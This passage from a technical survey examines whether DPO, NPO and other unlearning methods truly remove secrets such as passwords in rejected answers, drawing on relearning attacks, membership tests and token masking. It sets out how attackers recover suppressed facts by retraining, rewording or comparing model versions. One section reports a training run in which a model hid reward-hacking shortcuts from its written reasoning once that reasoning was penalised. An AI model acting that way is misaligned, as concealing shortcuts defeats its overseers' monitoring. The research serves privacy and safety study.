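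Activations can also reveal the subject of training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their originals on unrelated web text. The differences pointed to what each model had trained on. For example, they yielded words about cooking for a model trained on false claims about baking. An AI agent that could see such differences was over 30 times better at working out specific details of the training than agents that could only talk to the models. These models had ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow topic, and mixing in general text mostly removed the trace. Nobody knows whether a batch of rejected answers on one topic would leave a similar trace, though a broad preference dataset probably would not.

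The strongest recovery results require two versions of a model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with the versions from before and after unlearning can recover more of the forgotten text than someone with only the earlier version, in some tests twice as much. This held even when the developer had retrained the model without the text. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the same comparison made membership tests more accurate even for data nobody had asked to delete.

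Much of the recovered text in those experiments was already in the earlier version, so withdrawing that version would help. In Case B, by contrast, the reference model has never seen the password, so any trace of it lies in the change that preference training made. Publishing the reference model alongside the final one makes that change easier to measure.

### When detection is enough to do harm

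Sometimes the presence of a text in the training data is itself private. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing a disease. Someone who learns that a patient's record was in its training data can infer that the patient has the disease, without recovering any of the record's text. A rejected answer drawn from a user's conversation could expose the user in a similar way, if the topic is sensitive and the tester already has the conversation.

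People's preference between two answers is usually less sensitive than the text of the answers. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) cautions that a tester may guess the preference correctly just because one answer is plainly better. A fair measure of leakage has to compare the trained model with one that was not trained on the preferences.

Detecting a trace also does harm when it confirms an attacker's guess. *Privacy in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that phone numbers and identity numbers follow known formats, so an attacker can list the possibilities and test each one. The risk depends on how many possibilities there are and how well the test works. Suppose a rejected answer contained a four-digit code, and the test separates that code from the other 9,999 with an AUROC of 0.76. By the definition of AUROC, about 2,400 wrong codes would rank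 above the right one, compared with about 5,000 if the test were no better than chance. At an AUROC of 0.93, about 700 would, so the test would shorten the list without identifying the code.

However, the 0.76 is for typical programming answers, and a secret may be much easier to detect. If a rejected code's log-probability had fallen by tens of nats while the other codes barely moved, it would almost certainly stand out. If DPO had lowered every code equally, which the near-chance scores for identifiers suggest is possible, the test could not identify the rejected one. A tester could not find a random 16-token password this way because nobody can list its possible values, unless the drop is spread over its tokens so that the tester can check it piece by piece.

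An average score can hide leakage of individual texts. In experiments with unlearned image classifiers, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found more leakage when it tested the most vulnerable examples than when it tested random ones. A developer has both the reference model and the final one, so before release they can measure the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to each rejected answer. The most useful result is a list of the texts whose probability changed most, since a dataset with an average score near 0.5 could still contain one password that anyone with both models could confirm.

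## Whether later training can cancel what was learned

Later training can cancel a negative update, and whether the developer wants this depends on how the model first met the text. If the model learned the text in pretraining (case A), further fine-tuning may bring the suppressed text back. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are published, and some companies also sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private. If the model met the text only as a rejected response (case B), the negative update itself put the text there, and the developer would like later training to remove it.

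### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger test whether a model has lost certain facts without re-teaching it the facts they test it on. They object to counting the training steps a model needs to relearn those facts, because nobody knows how many steps a model that had really lost them would need.

The developer first collects facts that are independent of each other, so someone who knew all but one, plus the rest of the training data, still could not work out the last. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and unlearn both. A tester then plays the attacker by fine-tuning the unlearned model on T and measuring its accuracy on V. Since the facts in T don't reveal those in V, any accuracy on V beyond guessing must come from information that unlearning left in the weights. Fine-tuning on T can expose that information because the developer unlearned both sets in the same way. If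 unlearning trained the model to withhold such facts in general, fine-tuning that undoes this for T should undo it for V too.

A good unlearning method $U$ is one that does well against the strongest attack:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U} \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\left(\text{Attack}_T\left(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, and the average is over random splits. Deeb and Roger mainly studied one attack, ordinary fine-tuning on T, and summarised its success as

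$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

Most of their experiments used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
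| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous knowledge, with overlapping ones removed | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names and birth years | Fine-tuning just before the test |

In each run, T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the result would not depend on one wording.

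They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU scrambles the model's activations on the forget set, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. None is a preference loss, but gradient difference is close to one because DPO and NPO also run gradient ascent on the unwanted text. The main results come from runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

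### Facts from pretraining return

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Gradient difference and RMU had cut accuracy sharply before the retraining, so they would have appeared to work if only the model's answers had been tested.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the attacker's success because it counts lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62% after the attack. That is 37 points above guessing, compared with 45 for the original model, so about four fifths of the knowledge came back. The measurements are also uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither the guessing nor the uncertainty changes the conclusion that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

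Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning had been too gentle because it had to preserve the model's other abilities. They strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining. They also tested a model whose makers had added noise to its internal representations of harmful text to make harmful fine-tuning harder. With a wide enough search over training settings, retraining recovered as much accuracy as the same fine-tuning gave the original model.

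The retraining data does not need to concern the forgotten subject. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained two models to forget biology, using RMU and a method based on gradient ascent. After gradient ascent, accuracy on biology questions fell from 65% to 7% for Zephyr-7B and from 70% to 12% for Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning on general web text then brought them back to 65% and 71%. Some of that text may have mentioned biology, but a short run on mixed text could hardly reteach a whole subject. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the methods had taught the models a filter that blocks harmful questions.

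### Facts added by fine-tuning are a different case

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was under 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. After RMU it was high, as it had been for pretrained facts after all three methods.

A recovery rate under 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would achieve. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of them and retrained it on T, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, as one did in a related experiment, a 35% recovery rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%. By this test, two of the methods came close to removing the facts.

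Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found a related difference between pretraining and fine-tuning in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise passages the model had memorised in pretraining, such as the opening of a common software licence. The probe also recognised memorised passages it had not been trained on. But when they fine-tuned the model to memorise an invented string, the probe did no better than chance on it. Memories from the two stages seem to differ inside the model, at least at this size.

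But fine-tuned facts can also be hidden and come back. Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model that hid facts. They froze the second half of its layers and fine-tuned the first half on invented birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. Then they froze the first half instead and unlearned some of the birthdays, using others from the same dataset as the retain set. The first half still stored the facts, so the second half had to learn whose birthdays to withhold. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly brought the unlearned ones back to 83%.

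This experiment makes the low recovery rates more credible because it shows that the test can find fine-tuned facts when they are present. A high recovery rate proves that information stayed in the weights, but a low one could mean either that the information was removed or that each fact is hidden in a different place, so that exposing some does not expose the rest.

#### What the exception means for rejected text

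In case B, the password in a rejected response also arrives late in training, so its effect on the weights may be as shallow and as easy to reverse as that of the facts in Random Birthdays. One synthetic dataset cannot establish this, however. Each fact in Random Birthdays is a single year that the model learned from positive examples, whereas a password is much longer and in case B the model only trains against it. The three methods also gave conflicting results on this dataset, and nobody repeated the test with DPO or NPO.

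Unlearning works on the birthdays by lowering the probability of facts that the model gives too readily. After DPO, the probability of a rejected password is already too low, so more negative updates would push it further from its level in a model that never saw the password. To cancel the effect, the developer would have to train on the password again and raise its probability to exactly its level in the reference model.

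Roger's password experiment is close to a relearning test for case B. The passwords that the model later learned to produce in a new context serve as T, and the 128 held-out passwords serve as V. The model recovered about 2.8 of the 75 bits in each held-out password (less than 4%), whereas most of the content was recovered for facts from pretraining. The comparison is rough because Roger also kept training against the passwords in the original context throughout.

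### Relearning after DPO and NPO

*Erase or Hide?* includes both preference losses among the methods it tests. The researchers made two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion weights, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, forget facts about celebrities that they knew from pretraining. Every method reduced accuracy on those facts to 0%, from 92% for Llama and 79% for Qwen. The researchers then retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the facts and tested it on the rest. Separately, they retrained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts after retraining.

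| Method | Llama, 10% of facts | Llama, 30% of facts | Llama, unrelated data | Qwen, 10% of facts | Qwen, 30% of facts | Qwen, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% | 28% | 43% | 23% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% | 42% | 47% | 24% |
| DPO | 32% | 47% | 15% | 48% | 59% | 36% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% | 23% | 48% | 18% |
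| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% | 5% | 29% | 13% |

Some of the forgotten facts returned after every method, including DPO and NPO. Fewer returned after NPO than after gradient ascent or DPO in five of the six columns. The exception was Llama after training on unrelated data, where slightly more returned after NPO. The researchers' own method, in the last row, did best in every column.

The exact ranking is less reliable than the general pattern, because the tests appear to have been small. Several of the unrounded percentages match scores on a test of about twenty questions. For example, 68.42% is 13 out of 19, and 4.76% is 1 out of 21. On a test that small, a five-point gap between two methods may come from a single answer.

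The researchers trace the failures to neurons that learn to suppress a fact while the neurons that store it stay mostly intact. They estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answer before and after unlearning. If unlearning removes the fact, the neurons that had raised this probability should raise it less. In most of the unlearned models, the larger change was that other neurons lowered it more, and later training can disturb this suppression.

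Forgotten answers can also be recovered without retraining. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 14 billion weights to forget news articles, the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology. They then reworded the questions without changing the weights any further. This recovered 73% and 69% of the forgotten answers about the news after two versions of NPO, and 27% and 28% of those about the books. These figures may be somewhat high, because trying several wordings for each question gave the models extra chances to guess. But an answer that comes back without any change to the weights was still in the model, and retraining cannot have taught it.

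Rupa and Andy report the fastest recovery of a secret. They trained a tiny network of about 810,000 weights to complete a sentence containing a secret, then edited specific parts of the network until it no longer did so. When they trained the edited network on the secret itself, it gave the secret with more than 90% probability after one to three steps, depending on which part they had edited. They conclude that the edits had not removed the secret.

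The step count is weak evidence, for the reason Deeb and Roger give. Rupa and Andy do not report how many steps a network that had never learned the secret would have taken, and a network this small might also have needed very few. The unedited network took two steps by the same measure, although it had known the secret from the start. When they instead trained the edited network on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all fifty steps. The relearning experiment also used weight edits rather than a preference loss.

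### A large-scale analogy

The same gap between what a model shows and what it does has appeared in one of the most capable models of its time. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

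The case concerns behaviour, not memorised text, so it is no evidence about whether a password stays in the weights. It does show how a measurement can mislead. The penalty acted on written descriptions of shortcuts, and anyone who counted only those would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. A developer who judges unlearning by how rarely a model writes the forgotten text could make the same kind of mistake.

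### Training against facts the model never knew

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of case B with a preference loss. The researchers wanted to stop users from teaching a published model forbidden facts. They fine-tuned models on 180 of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then trained those models against facts about the other 20, whom the models had never encountered. Finally, they played the attacker and taught the models 200 facts about those 20 authors by ordinary fine-tuning.

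In one version of the experiment, the attacker taught the same facts that the developer had trained against, and in the other, different facts about the same authors. The table gives extraction strength after five passes over the attacker's data. Extraction strength scores, from 0 to 100, how much of an answer a model can complete word for word when given the start of that answer.

| Model | No negative training | NPO against other facts | NPO against the same facts | Gradient sealing against the same facts |
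|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.3 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19.4 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.6 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 6.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 26.4 | 25.6 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 90.9 | 93.2 | 66.7 | 45.1 |

In all six models, NPO against a set of facts made later learning of those facts slower than in models that had never seen them. This suggests that NPO had not stored the facts in a form that ordinary training could easily reuse. NPO against other facts about the same authors made little difference in most of the models.

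This counts against the simplest version of the worry that a model trained never to produce a text is partway to producing it. It does not refute Roger's version, because the attacker asked about the facts in the same way as the developer had, without a change of context that might reverse the sign of a stored memory. The attacker also supplied the same facts that the test measured, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would reveal facts it had seen only as negative examples. Testing that would require retraining on half of the rejected facts and measuring the other half. The scores may also be lower partly because NPO had made the answers less likely before the attack began.

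Li, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment on knowledge that a model already had (case A). They made Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology and then fine-tuned it on other documents from the same field. After this retraining, its accuracy was 36% if it had unlearned with NPO and 35% with RMU, against 65% for a model that had not unlearned anything. Deeb and Roger retrained on multiple-choice questions instead, searching over training settings, and recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on similar questions after RMU. An unlearned model that resists one round of retraining may therefore still recover the knowledge in a stronger round.

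### Methods designed to resist relearning

Several groups accept that ordinary negative updates hide information and have tried to design updates that do more.

SSIUU, the method in the last row of the *Erase or Hide?* results, targets the neurons that learn to suppress the forgotten answer. It adds a penalty to gradient difference for any change in the influence of neurons that already suppress that answer. Training can then lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening the neurons that support it. In case B no neurons support the password, so such a penalty would leave little for training to change, which may be the right outcome.

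Gradient sealing, the method in the last column of the table above, tries to block the route by which later training changes the model. Many language models contain gates, units whose output is almost flat when their input is far below zero. Training adjusts the weights of a gate in proportion to the slope of that output:

$$\text{gradient through the gate} = c\, \phi'(u)\, h, \qquad \phi'(u) \to 0 \text{ as } u \to -\infty$$

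Here $u$ is the gate's input, $\phi'$ is the slope, $h$ is the signal from earlier layers, and $c$ is the combined effect of the rest of the network. The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden examples to find which gates open. They then train the original model to keep those gates' inputs strongly negative on such text, while also suppressing the forbidden answers and preserving ordinary ability.

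The method ranked first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons on the invented authors, but its gains over NPO were often tiny. The average slope of the chosen gates fell by only about 24% on forbidden text, so the sealing was only partial. When the largest model was taught facts other than those used for sealing, it learned them about as well as it would have without any defence.

#### Erasing the difference between good and bad text

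*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) presents REPO, which uses the same preference pairs as DPO but trains the model differently. A small classifier uses the model's activations at each token to predict whether the token comes from a toxic or a harmless answer. The language model is trained to make the classifier fail, so that its activations on toxic answers become similar to those on harmless ones. A second loss keeps its predictions on harmless answers close to those of the reference model.

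Each model was fine-tuned on ten toxic examples to test whether the improvement lasts. The table gives the average toxicity of each model's responses to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, before | GPT-2 Medium, after | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
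| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| Original model | 0.513 | | 0.486 | |

On GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuning on ten examples undid 46% of DPO's improvement and 29% of REPO's. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples had very little effect on any of the three methods. Later training can therefore cancel part of what preference training achieved. Changing the activations directly, as REPO does, makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

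These experiments concern a tendency to write toxic text, learned from thousands of documents, rather than a single memorised passage. Also, when a model is trained to defeat one classifier, another may still succeed. Rupa and Andy found this with their own method, which trains a model so that their probe can no longer detect memorisation from its activations. In Pythia-70M, a new probe then labelled every held-out passage wrongly. An auditor who looked only at the 0% accuracy would have reported complete erasure. But reversing the probe's answers would have classified every passage correctly, so the activations still carried the information.

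### A proof for small networks

Theory offers one case in which gradient ascent really does undo training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study classifiers that sort examples into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. If training runs long enough, the weights of a linear classifier settle in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Those weights have a simple form:

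$$w = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its label, and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how much that example contributed to the weights. One step of gradient ascent on example $r$ subtracts a multiple of $y_r x_r$ from the weights. If the developer chooses the step size so that the multiple equals $\lambda_r$, the step removes that example's contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

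Retraining without example $r$ would give a slightly different result, because the other contributions would shift a little. Melamed and colleagues assume that the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in common, which keeps the shift small. They prove that one well-chosen step brings the weights close to a solution for the remaining data, both for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer.

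Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Their training texts share most of their words and grammar, and nobody can directly measure how much one document contributed. Melamed and colleagues also describe their criterion as necessary for successful unlearning, so meeting it does not guarantee success.

The formula bears on case B, though the paper does not discuss it. If the model never trained on example $r$, then $\lambda_r$ is zero and gradient ascent has no contribution to remove. Instead, it adds the example with a minus sign, as a new term $-c\, y_r x_r$, where $c$ depends on the step size. An ordinary training step of matching size would cancel this term, but the developer would need the example to take that step.

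### Starting again from fresh weights

If a developer cannot remove information from a model's weights, they can transfer the model's abilities to new weights. Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a student trained from random weights to match an unlearned teacher resists relearning much better than the teacher does.

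Information theory suggests why. Let $Y$ be the forgotten fact and let $O$ be all the teacher outputs that the student sees. The student's weights depend on the fact only through those outputs, so

$$I(\text{student}; Y) \le I(O; Y)$$

In distillation, the student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reflect, which may include an abnormally low probability for the right answer. If DPO has suppressed a password, the student could learn it only if the texts used for distillation prompted the teacher for it, which is unlikely for a random string.

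This takes nearly as much computing as training a model from scratch, so the researchers tried a less demanding procedure called UNDO. It adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by distillation, using the undamaged version as the teacher. They stopped the repair once the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Adding more noise made the model more resistant to relearning, so a developer can choose how much computing to spend on robustness.

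Starting the student from fresh weights seems to matter as much as the imitation. Rupa and Andy trained a student to imitate a teacher that had never memorised their secrets, but they started the student from weights that had. The student's recall fell from 98% to about 0.003%, and its general ability matched the teacher's. Yet a probe could pick out the memorised prefixes 92% of the time, compared with at most 66% for the teacher. The experiment used a tiny network and only nine secrets, and the probe did not test whether anyone could extract them.

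In case B, the developer usually has a more complete remedy that also takes less computing, because the reference model has never seen the rejected text. They can discard the trained model, delete the password from the preference data and repeat the preference stage from the reference model. The new weights then cannot depend on the password. Repeating this stage takes a small fraction of the computing that pretraining does, but the developer has to know which text to remove. If the text was in the pretraining data, there is no clean model to return to unless the developer filtered out the dangerous passages before pretraining. Such filtering also leaves less for later fine-tuning to bring back.

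## Deleting, masking or splitting sensitive spans before training

Repeating the preference stage without the password takes little computing, but a developer who finds the password before training has nothing to repeat. They can take it out of the data. Write $S$ for the password, $D$ for all the training data after cleaning, and $\theta$ for the finished weights. The weights depend on the password only through the data, so

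$$I(\theta; S) \le I(D; S)$$

If nothing left in the data depends on the password, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. That meets Deeb and Roger's strict criterion for removal for any loss, optimizer or value of $\beta$. This guarantee needs no relearning test, whereas every remedy applied after training has to be tested, and a stronger attack might overturn the result.

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, applies the same reasoning to dangerous knowledge. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses. One practical reason to filter before pretraining, according to Anthropic, is that unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful content without damaging other abilities. However, the condition in the formula is much harder to meet for bomb-making than for a password,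 because thousands of ordinary chemistry texts bear on how to make a bomb, while a random password usually appears in only one or two places.

### One rejected answer, five treatments

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant why a script cannot reach a database. The rejected answer reads, "The settings file has the password, kqzvwfhmrjtbxupd, so paste it into line 12." The preferred answer tells the user how to load the password from the file and does not include it. Each letter of the password is one token, and the password occurs nowhere else in training (case B).

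The log-probability that DPO and NPO lower splits into two sums over the tokens $y_t$ of the rejected answer:

$$\log p = \sum_{t \,\notin\, \text{password}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;+ \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{password}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$. The treatments differ in which part they keep and whether the letters stay in the model's context.

| Treatment | Loss on the letters | Model reads the letters | Better suited to |
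|---|---|---|---|
| Train against the whole answer | Yes | Yes | Case A |
| Delete the letters or use a placeholder | No | No | Case B |
| Mask the loss on the letters | No | Yes | Case B, if the surrounding text needs them |
| Split the letters across examples | Yes, piece by piece | Piece by piece | Neither |
| Apply the negative loss to the letters only | Yes, and little else | Yes | Case A |

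Roger's experiment shows that some of the password can resurface after training against the whole answer.

### Deletion and placeholders

Deletion removes the password's tokens from the loss and from the context used to predict the remaining tokens. The model still trains against "The settings file has the password, so paste it into line 12", which contains most of the lesson, and learns nothing about the password's characters, though it may learn something about the edit. Using one placeholder per token would reveal that the password had sixteen tokens, so a single placeholder for the whole span is safer.

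If a placeholder such as REDACTED appears in rejected answers and never in preferred ones, DPO can widen the gap between them just by making the placeholder less likely. The model would then learn to avoid the placeholder and might still print passwords. This is a prediction from the loss, not an experimental finding. A developer can guard against it by computing no loss on the placeholder, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did for pretraining in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They can also replace the real password with an invented one, so that any password the model learns to avoid is fake.

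### Masking the loss

Loss masking removes the loss terms for the password's letters but leaves the letters in the input. In DPO, the developer has to remove the same terms from the reference model's log-probability. The model still processes the password when it predicts later words, such as "so paste it into line 12". Backpropagation carries the gradient from those words back through the activations at the letters' positions, and the change to a weight includes products of this gradient and the activations that the letters produced. The update therefore depends on the letters, even though no part of it directly raises or lowers their probability.

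The effect of masked letters on training should depend on how useful they are for predicting the text that follows. Almost any password could come before "so paste it into line 12", so the effect here is probably weak. It would be strong if the answer printed the password again two lines later and the developer masked only one copy, because the loss on the unmasked copy would train against the same letters. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which uses a model's own probabilities to find private text, acknowledges that masked tokens stay visible as context. Any reduction in risk therefore has to be measured, since masking gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

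Models learn about tokens that carry no loss. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training on text that contains an invented marker word, with the loss masked wherever the model would have to predict that word. The model learns to change its behaviour when it sees the word, but not to write it. The researchers compared a 120-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained on the same data without the mask. After further fine-tuning on risky advice, the model trained with the mask was markedly safer in ordinary use. The researchers do not know why the mask matters so much.

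Masking is useful when a model should understand a passage without being able to produce it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) applies no loss to risky words and the ordinary loss to the safe words after them, so the model is trained to respond to risky text but not to write it. A variant penalises the risky words instead, which makes it a negative update on the span. Masking a password has no such advantage over deleting it, because the rest of the answer doesn't depend on the actual letters.

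The mask also has to be consistent across repeated passages. A developer who does not know which spans are sensitive might mask a random share of all tokens. If a password appears in sixty examples, as each of Roger's did, a fresh random choice each time would leave every letter exposed in some of them. Goldfish, a method described in *Surprise Masking*, avoids this by choosing tokens with a fixed rule based on the text just before them, so repeated passages lose the same tokens. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) ranks tokens by risk across the whole dataset and masks the riskiest share, so it can mask many tokens in a bad example and none in a clean one.

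### Splitting a secret across examples

A developer could cut the password into four pieces of four letters and put each in a different rejected answer. The dataset would still contain all 75 bits of the password, about 18.8 in each piece, though no single example would contain the whole password. Someone who recovered the pieces without their order would have only 24 arrangements to try.

Splitting a password may make matters worse with a preference loss. When the whole password is in one pair, DPO scales the gradient on every letter by the same weight, so suppressing one letter can be enough to shrink the gradient on the others. If the password is split into four pieces in four pairs, each pair has its own weight, and training keeps suppressing each piece until its own answer is unlikely enough. This could force the model to store something about every piece.

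Splitting also makes guesses easier to check. There are only 456,976 possible four-letter pieces, so a tester with both the reference model and the final model could compute the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each piece and look for unusually low values. These claims follow from the formulas, but no experiment has compared a split password with a whole one.

#### Whether models can rejoin the pieces

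A person can reassemble a password from its pieces, so it can leak even if the model never combines them. For facts and instructions, it matters whether the model can combine what it read in separate examples. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this because a developer who censors dangerous knowledge may leave hints to it scattered across many documents. In one task, a model fine-tuned on scattered hints about an unnamed city could state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. Models fine-tuned only on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models that saw only pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that produced them and compute its inverse. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) points out that in such work no single example was enough to identify the answer.

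Other tests found this ability weak. *Taken out of context* (2023) taught models about a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that replies in German. Some documents described this behaviour, and others named the company that released Pangolin. The prompt named only the company, so a model had to combine the two facts to know that it should answer in German. Scores were low, although GPT-3 models replied in German to most test inputs with one particular prompt. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that several models were poor at combining separately learned facts, and that training them on worked examples of such reasoning did not help much. It traced the problem to difficulty retrieving the facts.

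The results would fit together if models can combine scattered hints when the answer is something they already know. Paris accounts for all the hints at once, and the model learned about Paris in pretraining. Nothing the model knows connects the pieces of a random password, so it has no reason to join them unless the text says where each belongs. A weapon recipe is closer to the Paris case, because chemistry connects its steps. The models in these tests are several years old, and current systems may not share their weaknesses. All of them learned the hints by ordinary training, so it is unknown whether a model can combine pieces it saw only as rejected text.

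#### Unlearning in successive portions

Chunking has an unrelated meaning in unlearning research, where it refers to dividing the forget set rather than the secret. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) organised a competition, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, in which teams had to make two models forget synthetic stories, invented biographies with fake phone and Social Security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The organisers ran each team's code on private data, because a team with access to the data could have retrained the model on only the part it was meant to keep.

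The winning entry came from the National Technical University of Athens. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) used gradient difference, which tends to become unstable on a large forget set. They divided the forget set into portions, with 32 examples each in their best configuration, and unlearned the portions one at a time. Each portion got a fresh training run with the same settings, in which several retain examples followed every forget example. They updated only a small set of added weights.

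The table gives scores for the model with 7 billion weights. A membership score of 1 means a membership test did no better than chance. The combined score is the average of the other three.

| Entry | Forgetting and retention | Membership | General knowledge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portions of the forget set | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| Second place | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
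| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

The second-placed team did better than the winners on forgetting and general knowledge, but a membership test could still detect what its model had unlearned. The winners' good membership score depended on stopping training at the right moment. With four passes over each portion, the AUROC was 0.94, so the forgotten text was still too likely. With seven passes it was 0.29, so the text was now too unlikely. When asked for one forgotten birth date, the winners' model repeated "25" endlessly.

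Each portion contains complete documents, so the model still sees the secrets in them. This method makes negative updates steadier on text the model has already learned, but it would not reduce what the model learns from a password in a rejected answer.

### Applying the negative loss only to the secret

Most words in a forgotten biography are ordinary ones that a model needs elsewhere. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, therefore sort the words of each forget example into unwanted words, such as a birthplace, and general words. Their method, targeted preference optimization (TPO), then uses the loss

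$$L_{\text{TPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(\beta d) - \log p(\text{general words})$$

where $d$ is the average amount by which the raw scores of the unwanted words have fallen below the reference model's. The first term lowers those scores, and the second is ordinary training on everything else.

TPO's design is sensible for case A. When Zhou and colleagues used NPO on 5% of the TOFU biographies, the model's general ability score fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they limited NPO to the unwanted words, the score still fell by 74%, because the general words also became less likely. TPO includes ordinary training to prevent this. It is uncertain how much better TPO preserves general ability than NPO. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark and reported that Llama-2-7B's general ability was 0.59 after either one,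 against 0.63 before unlearning.

In case B the same design does almost the opposite of what the developer wants. One of Zhou and colleagues' ways to find unwanted words is to hide each word in turn and ask a small language model to guess it. Words it guesses correctly count as general, and the rest as unwanted. No model can guess a random password, so the method would always select it. The push on the raw scores is

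$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta d}}$$

shared equally among the unwanted tokens. It starts at 1 however probable they are, whereas gradient ascent and NPO start gently on tokens the model already predicts well. If a developer applied TPO to the rejected answer about the database, the second term would train the model to write "The settings file has the password", and the first would train it to avoid the sixteen letters that belong there.

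Wu and Zhou (2026) choose the tokens differently in *Unlearning What Matters*. They remove the nouns from the question and measure how far the probability of each answer token moves, then combine that with the model's uncertainty at that position:

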